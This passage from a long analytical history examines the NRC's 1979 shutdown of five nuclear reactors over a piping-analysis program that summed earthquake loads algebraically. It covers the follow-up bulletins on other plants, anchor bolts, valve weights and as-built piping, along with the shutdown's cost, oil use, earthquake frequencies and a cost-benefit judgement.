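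None of these counts exactly measures the effect of algebraic summation. Excess earthquake stress in the new results could also come from a corrected valve weight or a support in a different place, so some of the 12 cases in the table may not have resulted from the old formula. The soil model also reduced the shaking at Surry and may have hidden cases in which the formula had mattered. FitzPatrick gives the cleanest comparison because it stands on rock and its owner kept the original earthquake in its reanalysis. There, one pipe problem in 96 needed new hardware because of excess earthquake stress.

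## The search for the same error at other reactors

When Denton signed the March orders, NRC staff believed no other plants had the error. They then learned that Westinghouse had also used a program with algebraic summation. Westinghouse had supplied reactors to utilities across the country, so the staff could no longer confine the search to Stone and Webster's plants. On 14 April 1979 the NRC sent Bulletin 79-07 to every company that held an operating licence or a construction permit for a power reactor.

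### What the licensees had to report

Licensees of operating reactors had ten days to answer, and holders of construction permits had 45. The NRC asked for four things:

1. A list of the safety systems whose designers had combined earthquake loads by algebraic summation, or by either of two related methods that also let loads cancel wrongly.
2. The complete listing of the relevant parts of any program that used these methods.
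3. An account of how somebody had checked each of the plant's piping programs, either on benchmark problems or against another program.
4. A plan and schedule for redoing the affected analysis, with an estimate of how much the error reduced the plant's ability to withstand an earthquake in the meantime.

The NRC found the other plants through its first request, in which it asked about the formula itself. It could easily have missed them with the third, in which it asked only whether each program had correctly performed its "intended methodology", as ADLPIPE had.

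### Twenty-five reactors

The answers raised the number of operating reactors known to have the error from five to 25. In late June, Hendrie gave Congressman Dingell a preliminary estimate of about two dozen, half of which had used the method extensively, according to the NRC's letter. The list that the NRC sent Senator Hart, current on 5 October, showed that only eight of the 25 had used it extensively, including four of the original five.

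| Reactors | Where designers used algebraic summation | Shutdown over the error |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver Valley 1, FitzPatrick, Surry 1 and 2 | Extensively | Ordered |
| Maine Yankee | 19 lines | Ordered |
| Brunswick 1 and 2 | Extensively | Voluntary |
| Salem 1 | Extensively | Under an action letter |
| Indian Point 3 | Extensively | None |
| Cook 1 and 2 | Main reactor coolant loop, some other lines inside containment | None |
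| Robinson 2, Turkey Point 3 and 4, Zion 1 and 2 | Main reactor coolant loop | None |
| Pilgrim 1 | Recirculation and main steam lines | None, but faulty snubbers required one |
| Nine Mile Point 1 | Seven systems | None |
| Millstone 2 | Six systems | None |
| Millstone 1 | Two systems | None |
| Indian Point 2 | Ten lines | None |
| Ginna | Main steam and residual heat removal lines | None |
| Cooper | Safety relief valve lines | None |
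| Point Beach 1 and 2 | Four cooling-water lines in the radioactive waste system | None |

The number of affected lines is a poor measure of the danger. At Cook, Robinson, Turkey Point and Zion, the error affected the main coolant loop, whose rupture would cause a severe loss-of-coolant accident. But at Robinson, Turkey Point and Zion it affected nothing else, so it gave no reason to doubt the emergency cooling pipes. At these three sites, the error did not create the combination Denton had feared in March, an accident together with disabled safety systems.

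Point Beach was the least serious case. Its four lines had no role in shutting the reactor down or controlling an accident, and operators could isolate them. The staff gave the plant such low priority that by late June they had not found people to review it in detail.

Hendrie also told Dingell that the problem appeared to be limited to plants older than those the NRC was then reviewing. The October list includes four units still under construction: Salem 2 and Forked River in New Jersey, and two units of the Washington Public Power Supply System, WNP-1 and WNP-4. Salem 2's designers had used the method extensively, though not for the reactor coolant system. The owners of all four had to redo the work and make any modifications before the reactors could start.

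### Five programs and one mistake

NRC staff traced the method to five programs: Stone and Webster's SHOCK 2, Arthur D. Little's ADLPIPE, Westinghouse's WESTDYN, General Electric's DAPS, and the Franklin Institute's PIPDYN 2. Bill Russell, who managed the staff's work on the five plants, said at the briefing on 28 June that WESTDYN was based on ADLPIPE, according to the NRC's transcript. Westinghouse had hired Arthur D. Little and started with ADLPIPE, then developed it further and renamed it. As far as he knew, the other three programs had independent origins.

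At the same briefing, Commissioner Gilinsky was puzzled that so many firms had made the same mistake. He asked whether a standards committee had guided them or whether they checked their programs against one another. Hendrie suggested a "mysterious lemming-like force". Shao attributed the mistake to how new dynamic analysis was, and added that in ten years people might find the methods of 1979 wrong too.

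Gilinsky did not accept the comparison. He allowed that engineers might later find a better approach, but said that algebraic summation "seems to be dead wrong". He was right to distinguish an imperfect method from a wrong one. SRSS is an approximation that someone may improve on, but an engineer could have exposed the error in algebraic summation in 1970 by reversing an axis and analyzing the same pipe again. The field was new, which explains why firms tried different formulas, but not why they failed to make such a simple check.

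WESTDYN was derived from ADLPIPE, a clear case of the borrowing that Darrell Eisenhut suspected, so close agreement between the two programs would not have shown that either was correct.

### Whether the NRC applied one standard

Four reactors outside the original five had used the method extensively. The owner of Brunswick 1 and 2, in North Carolina, voluntarily shut down both units while the NRC staff were still debating what to do. Salem 1 stayed shut down under an immediate action letter, which the NRC used to hold a licensee to agreed steps without issuing a formal order. Indian Point 3, in New York, did not have to shut down.

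By the June briefing, Brunswick and Indian Point 3 were running with their reanalysis unfinished. Russell said the staff had looked at how the programs were used there and what conservative assumptions the designers had made elsewhere in the calculation. It had also estimated the corrected stresses by projecting from the old results, and had published safety evaluations explaining its reasons. When Indian Point 3 later shut down for refuelling, its owner had to complete all the work before restarting, which it expected to do in mid-December.

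Gilinsky asked whether the NRC was using a consistent standard for all the plants. Eisenhut thought it was. Edson Case, Denton's deputy, called it a consistent technical standard. He explained that for plants other than the original five, the staff and the owners had agreed on what to do before a restart, so the NRC had not needed to issue orders.

The outcomes give this claim some support. Seven of the eight reactors with extensive use shut down or stayed shut down for a time while the question was unresolved. Of the 17 with limited use, only Maine Yankee, whose use the staff had at first overestimated, had to shut down over the error. Indian Point 2, with ten affected lines, kept its permission to run.

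In March the NRC made the five plants shut down first and prove their case afterwards, but in April it let the other affected plants run while they prepared their answers, and asked them to estimate the effect of the error on safety in the meantime. Eisenhut said the staff had listed every affected plant and noted whether it was running. If a plant was off or about to shut down, the staff required a justification before it restarted. How the NRC treated a plant therefore depended partly on whether it was running, which has no bearing on whether its pipes would survive an earthquake.

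Eisenhut cited Brunswick and Pilgrim as examples of consistency because neither had restarted until the staff were satisfied. But both plants also had faulty hardware, which might have kept them shut down for some time even if the NRC had accepted their calculations. Pilgrim's owner discovered problems with snubbers during the review, and the plant's technical specifications, the operating limits in its licence, required a shutdown in that condition. Brunswick's owner had to correct undersized pipe supports.

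The NRC's treatment of Surry 1 is harder to defend. It refused to let the reactor start until its owner had completed all the pipe stress analysis, but in June it was letting Brunswick and Indian Point 3 run before their reanalysis was complete. Eisenhut said there were "major differences" in how those plants had used algebraic summation and in their original earthquake analysis, but did not describe them at the briefing. He also said that the owners of the plants under orders had been unable to resolve the issue. That was partly because the orders required them to redo the analysis, while the owners of the other plants could first argue that it was safe to wait.

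The best reason for the difference is that Stone and Webster's recalculations at Beaver Valley had found real stresses above the limit, while the projections for Brunswick and Indian Point 3 had satisfied the staff. Nobody made comparable projections for the five reactors shut down in March, so it is hard to know how many would have passed. The staff could fairly say that they wanted the same level of confidence in every plant, but they applied different rules about whether a reactor could run before they had it.

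The oldest reactors also raised the question of whether the NRC was treating plants consistently. Shao told the commissioners that Yankee Rowe and La Crosse had no specific earthquake design, and that Big Rock Point and Dresden 1 followed the ordinary building code. The NRC was examining such plants in its Systematic Evaluation Program, a review of 11 of the country's oldest reactors. The earthquake part of the review had begun about a year earlier. Shao argued that pipes and structures designed for pressure, wind and tornadoes also have some resistance to earthquakes. He cited a conventional power station in Nicaragua that was not designed for earthquakes but had suffered very little damage in shaking above 0.2 g.

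If that argument justified patience with Yankee Rowe, it also applied to Surry, whose pipes had the same kind of inherent strength and whose designers had at least tried to allow for earthquakes. The NRC's position makes more sense as enforcement of each plant's licence. The five plants' licences depended on a calculation that had turned out to be wrong, while the oldest plants had never had to provide one. This difference did not make the oldest plants any safer in an earthquake.

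### Anchor bolts and valve weights

The NRC was worried about pipe supports before it learned of the faulty program. On 8 March, the day of the Bethesda meeting about Beaver Valley, it issued Bulletin 79-02, *Pipe Support Base Plate Designs Using Concrete Expansion Anchor Bolts* (1979). Most pipe supports end in a steel plate fastened to a concrete wall or floor with bolts that expand inside drilled holes. During refuelling at Millstone 1 in the spring of 1978, the licensee had found broken supports for safety equipment. Many bolts in the undamaged supports were not properly tightened.

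At Shoreham, a plant under construction on Long Island, inspectors found more than half of the bolt installations deficient. The designers had also treated the plates as rigid, but nearly half were too flexible for that assumption. A plate that bends can lever against the concrete and put extra load on its bolts.

The NRC gave licensees 120 days to check their plates and bolts. A bolt had to be able to bear at least four or five times its design load, depending on its type. Where records were inadequate, a licensee could test one bolt on each plate, but had to test the plate's other bolts if that one failed. The NRC wrote that licensees did not need to shut down a reactor solely for this inspection.

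Five days later the NRC ordered the five plants into cold shutdown. The evidence about bolts was stronger in one respect, because supports at Millstone 1 had broken, whereas no pipe had failed because of Stone and Webster's program. Bad bolts could also weaken several safety systems at once in an earthquake. But the NRC had some reason to be patient about the bolts, because with the required safety factors a poorly installed bolt might still hold. It also did not yet know which plants had the worst bolts, and ordering immediate shutdowns over bolts could have meant stopping most of the industry.

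The inspections went slowly. Utilities formed an owners' group to prepare a joint answer, Teledyne Engineering Services' *Generic Response to USNRC I&E Bulletin Number 79-02* (1979). By November the NRC had found that licensees were not fully addressing its requests. Some might have left out supports whose steel was bolted directly to the concrete without a plate. Three plants had put bolts for safety-related pipes into concrete block walls, where tests showed that the bolts held much less. In the bulletin's second revision, also titled *Pipe Support Base Plate Designs Using Concrete Expansion Anchor Bolts*, the NRC extended the deadline for some of the testing to March 1980 or the plant's next long outage, and temporarily let licensees use lower safety factors.

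Errors in valve weights mattered less. Beaver Valley 1, North Anna 1 and Salem 1 had all reported finding wrong weights for Velan's check valves. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Bulletin 79-04, *Incorrect Weights for Swing Check Valves Manufactured by Velan Engineering Corporation* (1979), drawings listed the six-inch valve at 225 pounds when it weighed 450. The errors for smaller valves were 25 to 35 pounds. An NRC engineer visited the manufacturer in Montreal within days of the bulletin. According to Clemenson's *Trip Report to Velan Engineering Corporation* (1979), the company was reviewing the weights of all the nuclear valves it had made since 1968.

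The plants that had answered by June reported only one overstressed hanger and some adjustments to others. Even when a valve's weight had to be doubled in the calculations, its support often had enough spare strength to carry the difference. *Closeout of IE Bulletin 79-04*, a 1985 review by Parameter, Inc. for the NRC, also lists wrong weights for other valves as a remaining concern.

### Plants that did not match their drawings

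Engineers redoing the calculations had to look at the pipes, and this exposed a larger problem. By late June the staff had found significant differences between design and construction at 11 operating reactors. In one case the design showed a straight run of pipe, but the installed pipe had a bend that shifted it six feet sideways over 13 feet. Some licensees looking for anchor bolts found that the whole support was missing.

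On 2 July the NRC issued Bulletin 79-14, *Seismic Analyses for As-Built Safety-Related Piping Systems* (1979), with a list of these reactors. St. Lucie in Florida lacked some earthquake supports and had others on the wrong pipes. Nine Mile Point 1 also lacked supports, and at Ginna some did not match the design. At Davis-Besse in Ohio, builders had left stiffening plates off the supports of the main steam lines, which an earthquake would have overstressed.

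Nine of the 11 reactors are also on the NRC's list of plants that used algebraic summation. Their owners had been comparing pipes with drawings because of the calculation error, so they had more opportunity to find defects. The overlap therefore does not show that these plants were unusually badly built. The other two, St. Lucie and Davis-Besse, did not have the calculation error, which suggests that the problem was common and that many owners had not yet looked.

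The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the industry, had petitioned the NRC on 28 March to have plants inspected for exactly this kind of discrepancy. In Bulletin 79-14 the NRC required it for all safety-related pipes at least 2½ inches in diameter, and for smaller ones in the highest earthquake category if a computer had analysed their motion. The work had three deadlines:

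| Time from 2 July | What the licensee of an operating reactor had to do |
|---|---|
| 30 days | List the drawings and other documents that supplied the data for its earthquake analysis |
| 60 days | Inspect accessible pipes in one system of each redundant set, and in every system without a backup |
| 120 days | Inspect everything else, including areas that people could not normally enter with the reactor running |

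Inspectors had to check each pipe run against the documents, comparing its shape, the position, type and clearance of its supports, and the location and weight of its valves. If they found a discrepancy, the licensee had to work out whether the system would still function in an earthquake. The licensee could then either redo the analysis for the pipe as built or change the pipe to match the drawing. Checking one of two redundant systems first made sense because it gave some early assurance that at least one would survive an earthquake.

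The reinspection was slow. Davis-Besse's *Seismic Analysis For As-Built Safety Related Piping Systems*, dated 1 October 1979, gives results only for pipes in normally accessible areas. For Hatch 1 in Georgia, the *Summary Report IE Bulletin 79-14* describes, in sequence, field inspection, screening of discrepancies, new stress analysis, evaluation of supports, and modifications. Stone and Webster's engineers had spent months on much the same work at Surry and Beaver Valley, and the NRC was now asking the whole industry to do it.

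The NRC did not estimate the cost of the checks in any of the four bulletins. The cost was spread over dozens of utilities and several years, and was often mixed with that of other repairs. The checks also took engineers' time, which was then unavailable for other safety work. In a 1981 survey of utilities, the NRC concluded that the pace and nature of its own regulatory actions had created a "potential safety problem". The survey covered all the NRC's activities, so it does not show how much of the burden came from checking pipes.

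At the end of 1985, more than six years after Bulletin 79-07, Parameter, Inc.'s *Closeout of IE Bulletin 79-07* recommended closing the matter for 111 of 124 facilities, including some under construction, and proposed further work on the other 13. It left the final check of licensees' actions to the inspections under Bulletin 79-14. In January 1995 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1995) reminded licensees that its guidance on whether a defective pipe or support could stay in service still referred to the criteria in the bulletins on bolts and as-built piping.

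## What the shutdown cost and how large the danger was

A reactor costs its owner nearly as much idle as running, because most of the expense is in building it. The main extra cost of a shutdown is the fuel that other power stations burn to replace the reactor's output. At Maine Yankee, replacement power from oil cost 2.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, and nuclear fuel cost 0.33 cents. For an 830-megawatt reactor running at 95% of capacity, the difference is about $450,000 a day.

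The NRC collected such figures from the utilities for Senator Hart and found they agreed with its own calculations. It made no estimate for Surry 2, which would have been out of service anyway. The table's day counts and totals are not the NRC's. Each day count runs from the shutdown (for Beaver Valley, from the order) until the NRC let the reactor operate again, and each total is the day count multiplied by the daily figure.

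| Reactor | Net cost per day | Oil per day (barrels) | Days | Total cost | Total oil (barrels) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Maine Yankee | $450,000 | 28,000 | 70 | $31.5 million | 2.0 million |
| Surry 1 | $340,000 | 23,000 | 160 | $54.4 million | 3.7 million |
| FitzPatrick | $330,000 | 24,000 | 152 | $50.2 million | 3.6 million |
| Beaver Valley 1 | $160,000 | Coal instead | 148 | $23.7 million | None |
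| All four | $1,280,000 | 75,000 | 530 | About $160 million | 9.3 million |

The total depends on how much the reactors would have run, which the utilities assumed was between 74% and 95% of capacity. At 65%, the rate the Energy Department used for most of its own estimates, the cost falls to about $130 million. But the utilities priced oil at $16 to $18 a barrel, and the price rose steeply during 1979. Every extra dollar per barrel would have added about $9 million. Surry 1 stayed off for another 64 days after the NRC lifted its suspension, because of the separate concerns about bolts and drawings. Counting those days adds $22 million. None of these figures includes the engineers' time or the new hardware.

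### An oil shortage

The order came when oil was already scarce. According to Devanney, the Iranian revolution had taken five million barrels a day off the world market, and the price rose from about $13 a barrel early in 1979 to $30 at the end of the year. The NRC's decision made the shortage slightly worse, by the 75,000 barrels a day in the table, or 1.5% of the supply lost from Iran.

The Energy Department's Economic Regulatory Administration thought the extra oil use would be higher because it did not accept that Beaver Valley's replacement power would come from coal. It argued that if Duquesne Light burned more coal, less coal-fired power would be left to send to other regions, and they would burn oil. Kenneke noted that this apparently assumed every coal-fired station in the country was already fully used. On that assumption, replacing the four reactors' power took about 92,000 barrels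 of oil a day. The House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations held a hearing on the wider question of how much oil nuclear power saved, with three witnesses scheduled to argue that the industry exaggerated and two industry representatives to defend its claims.

The day after the orders, the Associated Press gave a lower figure of about 60,000 barrels of oil a day for all five plants. It seems to have counted only the energy in the electricity. A power station that burns oil loses roughly two-thirds of the heat, so it needs about three times as much oil.

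Denton told reporters that there might be local power shortages, as the Fort Myers News-Press reported. The forecasts for the summer made this look unlikely. Kenneke listed the generating capacity that each region would have to spare above its expected demand:

| Region | Spare capacity without the reactors (MW) | As a share of demand |
|---|---:|---:|
| New England | 2,896 | 19% |
| Beaver Valley's power pool | 2,844 | 25% |
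| Virginia and the Carolinas | 5,141 | 18% |
| New York | 6,639 | 31% |

The figure for Beaver Valley's pool is the least comparable because Kenneke deducted scheduled outages from the others but not from this one. Nobody had calculated the chance that enough other stations would break down to cause a blackout, but with reserves this large, the shutdown mainly affected spending and oil use.

Devanney quotes Hendrie as telling a Senate hearing that the shutdown would "cost consumers an arm and a leg". The Senate Subcommittee on Nuclear Regulation (1979) and a House subcommittee on energy and the environment both held hearings on the shutdowns. Members of the public wrote in on both sides. The Virginia couple compared the order to halting all driving, but the NRC (1979) filed letters from people who applauded it, at least two of them written within four days of the order. The agency replied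 to these supporters that it intended to return the plants to safe operation.

### Who paid

Customers initially paid for the replacement power. The Pennsylvania utilities passed on its price through the net energy clause in their bills, a charge that rises and falls automatically with the cost of fuel. It took 14 years to settle whether the companies could keep the money.

The state's Public Utility Commission opened an investigation in July 1979, while Beaver Valley was still shut. An administrative law judge recommended no refund because the design of the pipes had not been imprudent. The commission rejected this recommendation in February 1981, ruling that Duquesne Light had to prove it had not failed to take steps that could have averted the order. It later ordered the company to refund $13.6 million, including interest. Crumlish (1986), in *Duquesne Light Co. v. Pennsylvania Public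 Utility Commission*, set aside the finding of liability because nobody had told the company before the hearings that its conduct in the months before the shutdown was at issue. Duquesne then settled for $15.3 million.

The commission's formula for the refund provides an independent check on the NRC's figure. The commission assumed that the plant would have run at 80% of its 810 megawatts, and that replacement power cost $14.199 per megawatt-hour while nuclear fuel would have cost $2.764. The difference comes to about $178,000 a day for the whole plant, 11% more than the NRC's estimate, and $26.3 million for the 148 days.

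Pennsylvania Power, which owned 17.5% of the plant, held out longer. It argued that it should not pay for Duquesne's conduct and that this conduct had not caused the shutdown. McGinley (1993), in *Pennsylvania Power Co. v. Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission*, ruled against it and left a $3.9 million refund plan in place. The court held that a utility must bear the loss when a contractor it chose fails, because it would have no reason to pursue the contractor if it could charge its customers instead.

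The evidence in that case included a document that the NRC had not seen before the shutdown. In December 1978 a Duquesne engineer, J. J. Lynch, spent two days auditing the plant's design records at Stone and Webster's offices. In his report of 17 January 1979, he questioned whether the piping design was adequate, because the two calculations differed. Duquesne sent the report to Stone and Webster, asking for an answer by 1 March, and sent the NRC a copy in April or May. An earlier copy might have saved several weeks, because the NRC was then passing the question between its own offices.

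These two owners, who together held 65% of Beaver Valley, therefore bore the loss themselves, though households had lent them the money for years. FitzPatrick belonged to a state authority without shareholders, so its customers presumably bore most of the cost.

### How often such an earthquake comes

On 27 March 1979 Denton told a Senate subcommittee that he roughly estimated the chance of an earthquake stronger than the design basis earthquake at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year at each of the four sites. He put the chance of one stronger than the operating basis earthquake at about five times as high.

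When Hart asked for more detail, NRC staff used published studies to estimate return periods, the long-run average times between earthquakes of a given strength or greater at a site. They compared peak ground accelerations in one method and whole response spectra in the other. They used the second method because the standard shape of the spectrum had changed since the plants were designed. An earthquake with the newer shape could match the old design curve at a lower peak acceleration, and earthquakes with lower peak accelerations are more frequent.

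| Site | Design peak acceleration | Return period by peak acceleration (years) | Return period by spectrum (years) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Surry | 0.15 g | More than 2,500 | 500 to 2,500 |
| FitzPatrick | 0.15 g | More than 1,000 | 300 to 4,000 |
| Beaver Valley | 0.125 g | 1,000 to 10,000 | 800 to 7,000 |
| Maine Yankee | 0.10 g | 250 to 3,500 | 50 to 700 |

The ranges are wide because the evidence consists mostly of old accounts of what people felt, which seismologists must convert into accelerations with few instrument records from the eastern United States. The NRC warned that estimates for a single site could differ by more than a factor of ten depending on the assumptions, and that experts disagreed about those assumptions. It thought the better soil model brought the relevant figures for Surry and Beaver Valley back to roughly those in the peak-acceleration column.

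Suppose that all four sites had kept a reactor running for the five months that most of the reanalysis took. On Denton's figures, the chance that at least one site would have had an earthquake beyond its design is

4 × (5/12) × 1/10,000 ≈ 0.02%

at the low end and ten times that, about 0.2%, at the high end. The shortest return periods in the spectrum column raise it to 1.1%, and three-quarters of that comes from Maine Yankee alone.

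Denton described the danger in stronger terms to Hussey, the company president in Maine. He wrote that the error could lead to overstressed pipes in earthquakes that "could reasonably be expected" during the plants' lifetimes. His testimony implies a 0.4% to 4% chance that a given site would exceed its design basis earthquake over a 40-year licence, which is low for something that could reasonably be expected. The phrase fits better if he meant smaller earthquakes, for which his figures give a chance of 2% to about 18%.

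### From an earthquake to an accident

These are chances of an earthquake. The chance of an accident could be lower or higher, for different reasons.

The danger could be lower because design margins keep a pipe from breaking as soon as the shaking exceeds the design figure. The kind of accident Denton feared also required both a coolant pipe and the emergency cooling to fail.

It could be higher because the NRC issued the March orders out of concern that some pipes might not withstand even the design basis earthquake. In that case, weaker earthquakes, which are more common, would matter too. The NRC could estimate how much weaker only for Beaver Valley. About 95% of the calculated stresses and loads there would have stayed within their limits up to the design basis earthquake of 0.125 g. The other 5% might have stayed within them only up to a much lower level, possibly 0.05 g, which is below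 the operating basis earthquake of 0.06 g that the reactor was supposed to keep running through. The staff thought that such an earthquake would come once in hundreds of years or more, compared with thousands for the design basis earthquake.

A load above its limit would not necessarily break a pipe. The NRC reached the 95% figure by using the more favourable soil model and leaving out one kind of load that the current engineering code no longer required. A stricter calculation would have found more loads above their limits. The NRC stressed that the estimate was rough and that the reanalysis was not designed to produce it.

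The agency also told Hart it estimated that the "seismic design deficiencies recently identified" raised both the overall risk and the probability of a core melt to three or four times what the *Reactor Safety Study* had calculated in 1975. The agency did not show how it made the estimate.

The study had put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Tripling or quadrupling that adds between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6,700, which is about as large as the lower end of Denton's range for the earthquake itself. If an earthquake beyond the design came only once in 10,000 years, every one of them would have had to melt the core, and some smaller earthquakes as well, to add that much risk. If it came once in 1,000 years, one in seven to ten would have been enough. Either way, the NRC must have assumed that the faulty pipes were very likely to fail in a strong earthquake, so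 its estimate is better read as pessimistic.

The baseline was uncertain as well. Time magazine reported in its coverage of Three Mile Island that the NRC had withdrawn its endorsement of the study in January 1979, after critics persuaded it that the statistics were too weak to support the conclusions. An estimate of three or four times the baseline was therefore also doubtful, but nobody at the NRC had a better number.

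### The earthquake of 17 April

At 9.34 p.m. on 17 April 1979, five weeks after the orders, a magnitude 4.0 earthquake struck near Brunswick, Maine, about 10 km west of Maine Yankee, one of the plants ordered to shut down. Its reactor had been off since 15 March.

People felt the earthquake across much of New England, but it did no damage. Staff in the plant's control room noticed it, but those in the containment did not. The site's one working strong-motion instrument was set to start when vertical acceleration reached 0.01 g, and it did not start. The plant's design basis earthquake had a vertical acceleration of about 0.067 g, so the shaking was less than a sixth as strong. Seismographs recorded about 30 aftershocks in the next 24 hours, the largest of magnitude 2.8, and the NRC supplied instruments for a temporary network to monitor the area through the summer.

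Shaking that weak would not have threatened the pipes even if the reactor had been running. But the earthquake did support the short return periods for the site. The staff had estimated that an earthquake of about magnitude 4.0 would match Maine Yankee's operating basis spectrum, and that one would come every 20 to 100 years. They told Hart that another earthquake of the same size, if it happened close to the plant, might equal or exceed the operating basis earthquake.

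### How strong the pipes turned out to be

Engineers in 1979 had reasons to think that steel pipes would survive more than the calculations allowed, some of which appear in the testimony Kenneke attached to his memorandum. Allowable stresses come from tests in which a steady load pulls on the metal until it gives way. An earthquake, however, delivers a limited amount of energy and keeps reversing direction, so a pipe that has begun to yield is soon pushed back. Yielding also absorbs energy, which Denton's staff thought could reduce the calculated acceleration for vital piping by as much as a third. If one support fails, neighbouring supports can often take over its load. The staff estimated that the criteria for hospitals, schools and large apartment buildings were 8 to 20 times less conservative than those for a nuclear plant facing the same earthquake.

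Better evidence came in the 1980s. In July 1983 Denton and a colleague proposed a review of the NRC's piping requirements, and the agency set up a Piping Review Committee. One of its task groups wrote the NRC's *Evaluation of Other Dynamic Loads and Load Combinations* (1984). The group reported that engineers had examined conventional power stations and petrochemical works after severe earthquakes, and that pipes of the type used in nuclear plants generally had not ruptured. It also studied water hammer, the jolt a pipe receives when moving water stops suddenly or steam collapses. About 150 such events had occurred in nuclear plants over some 20 years. They had mostly damaged hangers and supports, and only one, at Indian Point 2 in 1972, had caused a major rupture.

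The group recommended that designers of Westinghouse and Combustion Engineering reactors no longer have to assume that an earthquake and a complete break of the main coolant pipe happen together. That combination was the first half of the accident Denton had described in 1979, and four of the five shutdown reactors came from those two suppliers. The change did not address his whole argument, since it applied only to the main coolant piping and left the requirements for emergency cooling as they were. The group also warned that the supports of heavy components needed special attention, because a falling pump or steam generator could break a pipe that would otherwise hold.

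The full committee studied earthquake experience, tests and calculations, and concluded that the NRC's criteria were so conservative that they made plants less reliable in normal operation, according to *Response Margins Investigation of Piping Dynamic Analyses Using the Independent Support Motion* (Bezier, Wang and Reich, 1988). A pipe designed for very large earthquake loads needs many supports and snubbers. In 1984 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers approved higher damping values, which lower the calculated loads, and the NRC endorsed them with restrictions in 1986. By then, owners had used them in several cases to remove snubbers.

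In the later 1980s the Electric Power Research Institute, the American utilities' research body, and the NRC shook several dozen pressurised pipe fittings at levels far above the code's limits. The fittings that failed usually cracked and leaked after many cycles of bending. They did not collapse at the first strong jolt, which is the kind of failure that comparing peak stress with a limit implicitly guards against.

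In August 2011 a magnitude 5.8 earthquake in central Virginia shook the two reactors at North Anna, which belonged to the same company as Surry, beyond their design basis. Both shut down automatically. Inspectors found no significant damage to safety equipment, and the NRC let the reactors restart in November. This is good evidence about margins in pipes that engineers had analysed and supported properly, but weaker evidence about Surry in 1979. North Anna was not among the plants with the faulty calculation, and a support that is missing or too weak provides no margin.

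Other findings should also reduce confidence in the plants' safety. The NRC started a research programme to measure the conservatism in earthquake design, using the Zion plant in Illinois as an example. In *Subsystem Response Analysis for the Seismic Safety Margins Research Program*, Chuang and Shieh calculated the bending moment at one pipe junction many times while varying the earthquake, soil, building and pipe within plausible limits. About a third of the results differed from the median by more than a factor of 2.5, and the most extreme was about 20 times the median. When they varied only the earthquake record, the typical spread fell to a factor of about 1.35, so most of the uncertainty came from not knowing the properties of the soil, building and pipe. The 31% error in the ADLPIPE example is modest by comparison. However, designers leave margin for ordinary uncertainty, which makes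 some loads too high and others too low, whereas the algebraic program could remove a load altogether without anyone noticing.

Engineers have learned since 1979 that the pipes are stronger than they thought, but strong shaking may also be more frequent than seismologists thought. Decades after the shutdown, in its screening of Generic Issue 199, the NRC concluded that the earthquake risk at some plants in the central and eastern United States might be higher than it had estimated, based on new models of where earthquakes start and how the ground carries the shaking.

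### Whether the order was worth its cost

Devanney believes that the NRC inflicted great harm on the public to avoid a tiny chance that a pipe support would fail. He puts the cost at $350 million or more, about twice the total in the table above, not counting longer queues for petrol. He assumes that the order raised oil use by 180,000 barrels a day for three months, at $20 a barrel. The Energy Department's estimates imply about 175,000 barrels a day if all five reactors would otherwise have run constantly at full power and oil replaced all their output. But Surry 2 was out of service, Beaver Valley's owner replaced much of its power with coal, and no reactor runs at full power all the time. He also does not subtract the cost of the nuclear fuel that the owners saved. His estimate of three months is too short, though, since the four shutdowns in the table averaged more than four months.

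He also writes that the program calculated earthquake loads at one-third to one-sixth of their correct values. That may well be true of some individual loads, but it does not fit the reanalysis of the pipes in general, where excess earthquake stress led to new hardware in only about one pipe problem in 20.

His argument holds after these corrections, because $160 million is still a great deal to pay for a few months of extra safety. The repairs do not count as a benefit of the shutdown, because the NRC could have required them while letting the plants run. The shutdown's only benefit was to remove the danger during the wait. The four reactors were off for a combined 530 days, or about one and a half reactor-years, so the cost was roughly $110 million per reactor-year. Dividing this by the yearly chance of an accident gives the damage, in lives as well as property, that a core melt would have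 had to do for the shutdown to be worth its cost.

| Assumption | Added chance of a core melt, per reactor per year | Damage at which the shutdown breaks even |
|---|---:|---:|
| The NRC's three- to fourfold increase | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6,700 | $1,100 billion to $730 billion |
| Every earthquake beyond the design melts the core, at Denton's higher frequency | 1 in 1,000 | $110 billion |
| The same for Maine Yankee, with its own costs and its shortest return period | 1 in 50 | $8 billion |

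The American economy produced about $2,600 billion in 1979. Even on the NRC's own estimate, which was already pessimistic, the order was very hard to justify by its costs and benefits. The last line would make it easy to justify, but it combines the worst reading of the earthquake record with the certainty of a disaster, at the plant that turned out to have the fewest affected pipes.

The usual reply is that Denton must be judged by what he could have known on 13 March 1979. According to McGinley, Stone and Webster's calculations from the weekend before the order showed stresses at three times the allowable level, and nobody could say how many other pipes were as overstressed. Without the committee's findings, the tests or the evidence from North Anna, Denton could reasonably have feared that the true figure lay near the lower lines of the table.

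This supports Denton's decision to stop the reactors, but it does not excuse the NRC's failure to do the calculation. The earthquake frequencies he gave the Senate two weeks after the order came from existing studies. The utilities could have supplied the cost of replacement power by telephone. The missing number was the chance that the pipes would fail in a strong earthquake, but trying a range of guesses would have shown how much the result depended on it.

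The reply is also weaker for the later months of the shutdown. The evidence at the time could support a two-week shutdown to find out how bad the problem was, which would have cost about $18 million. In June the staff learned that most of the hardware changes they had examined at Surry 1 had nothing to do with the program's formula. They were also letting Brunswick and Indian Point 3 run with their reanalysis unfinished. Beaver Valley, FitzPatrick and Surry 1 stayed shut for roughly two more months, at $830,000 a day. Devanney criticizes the order of 13 March, but his criticism applies better to the continued shutdown that summer.

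David Wigginton, the NRC's project manager, later gave evidence in the Pennsylvania case that Beaver Valley had to shut because the plant as built differed from its drawings, which made a proper reanalysis impossible in March. William Russell, another NRC official, said that the shutdown would probably have been avoided if Stone and Webster had by then given him everything in its report of 20 April 1979. If he was right, the reactor stayed shut for another 110 days after 20 April, at a cost of about $18 million, because the information reached the NRC after the shutdown order.

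## Other cases in which the NRC acted, or held back, on analysis

Fifteen days after the NRC ordered the five reactors shut, part of the core melted in a reactor at Three Mile Island designed by Babcock and Wilcox. Some other Babcock and Wilcox reactors kept running. Senator Hart asked the NRC why it had shut five plants within days over a possible earthquake, but had not shut every plant of the Three Mile Island type after an actual accident.

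### The Babcock and Wilcox reactors

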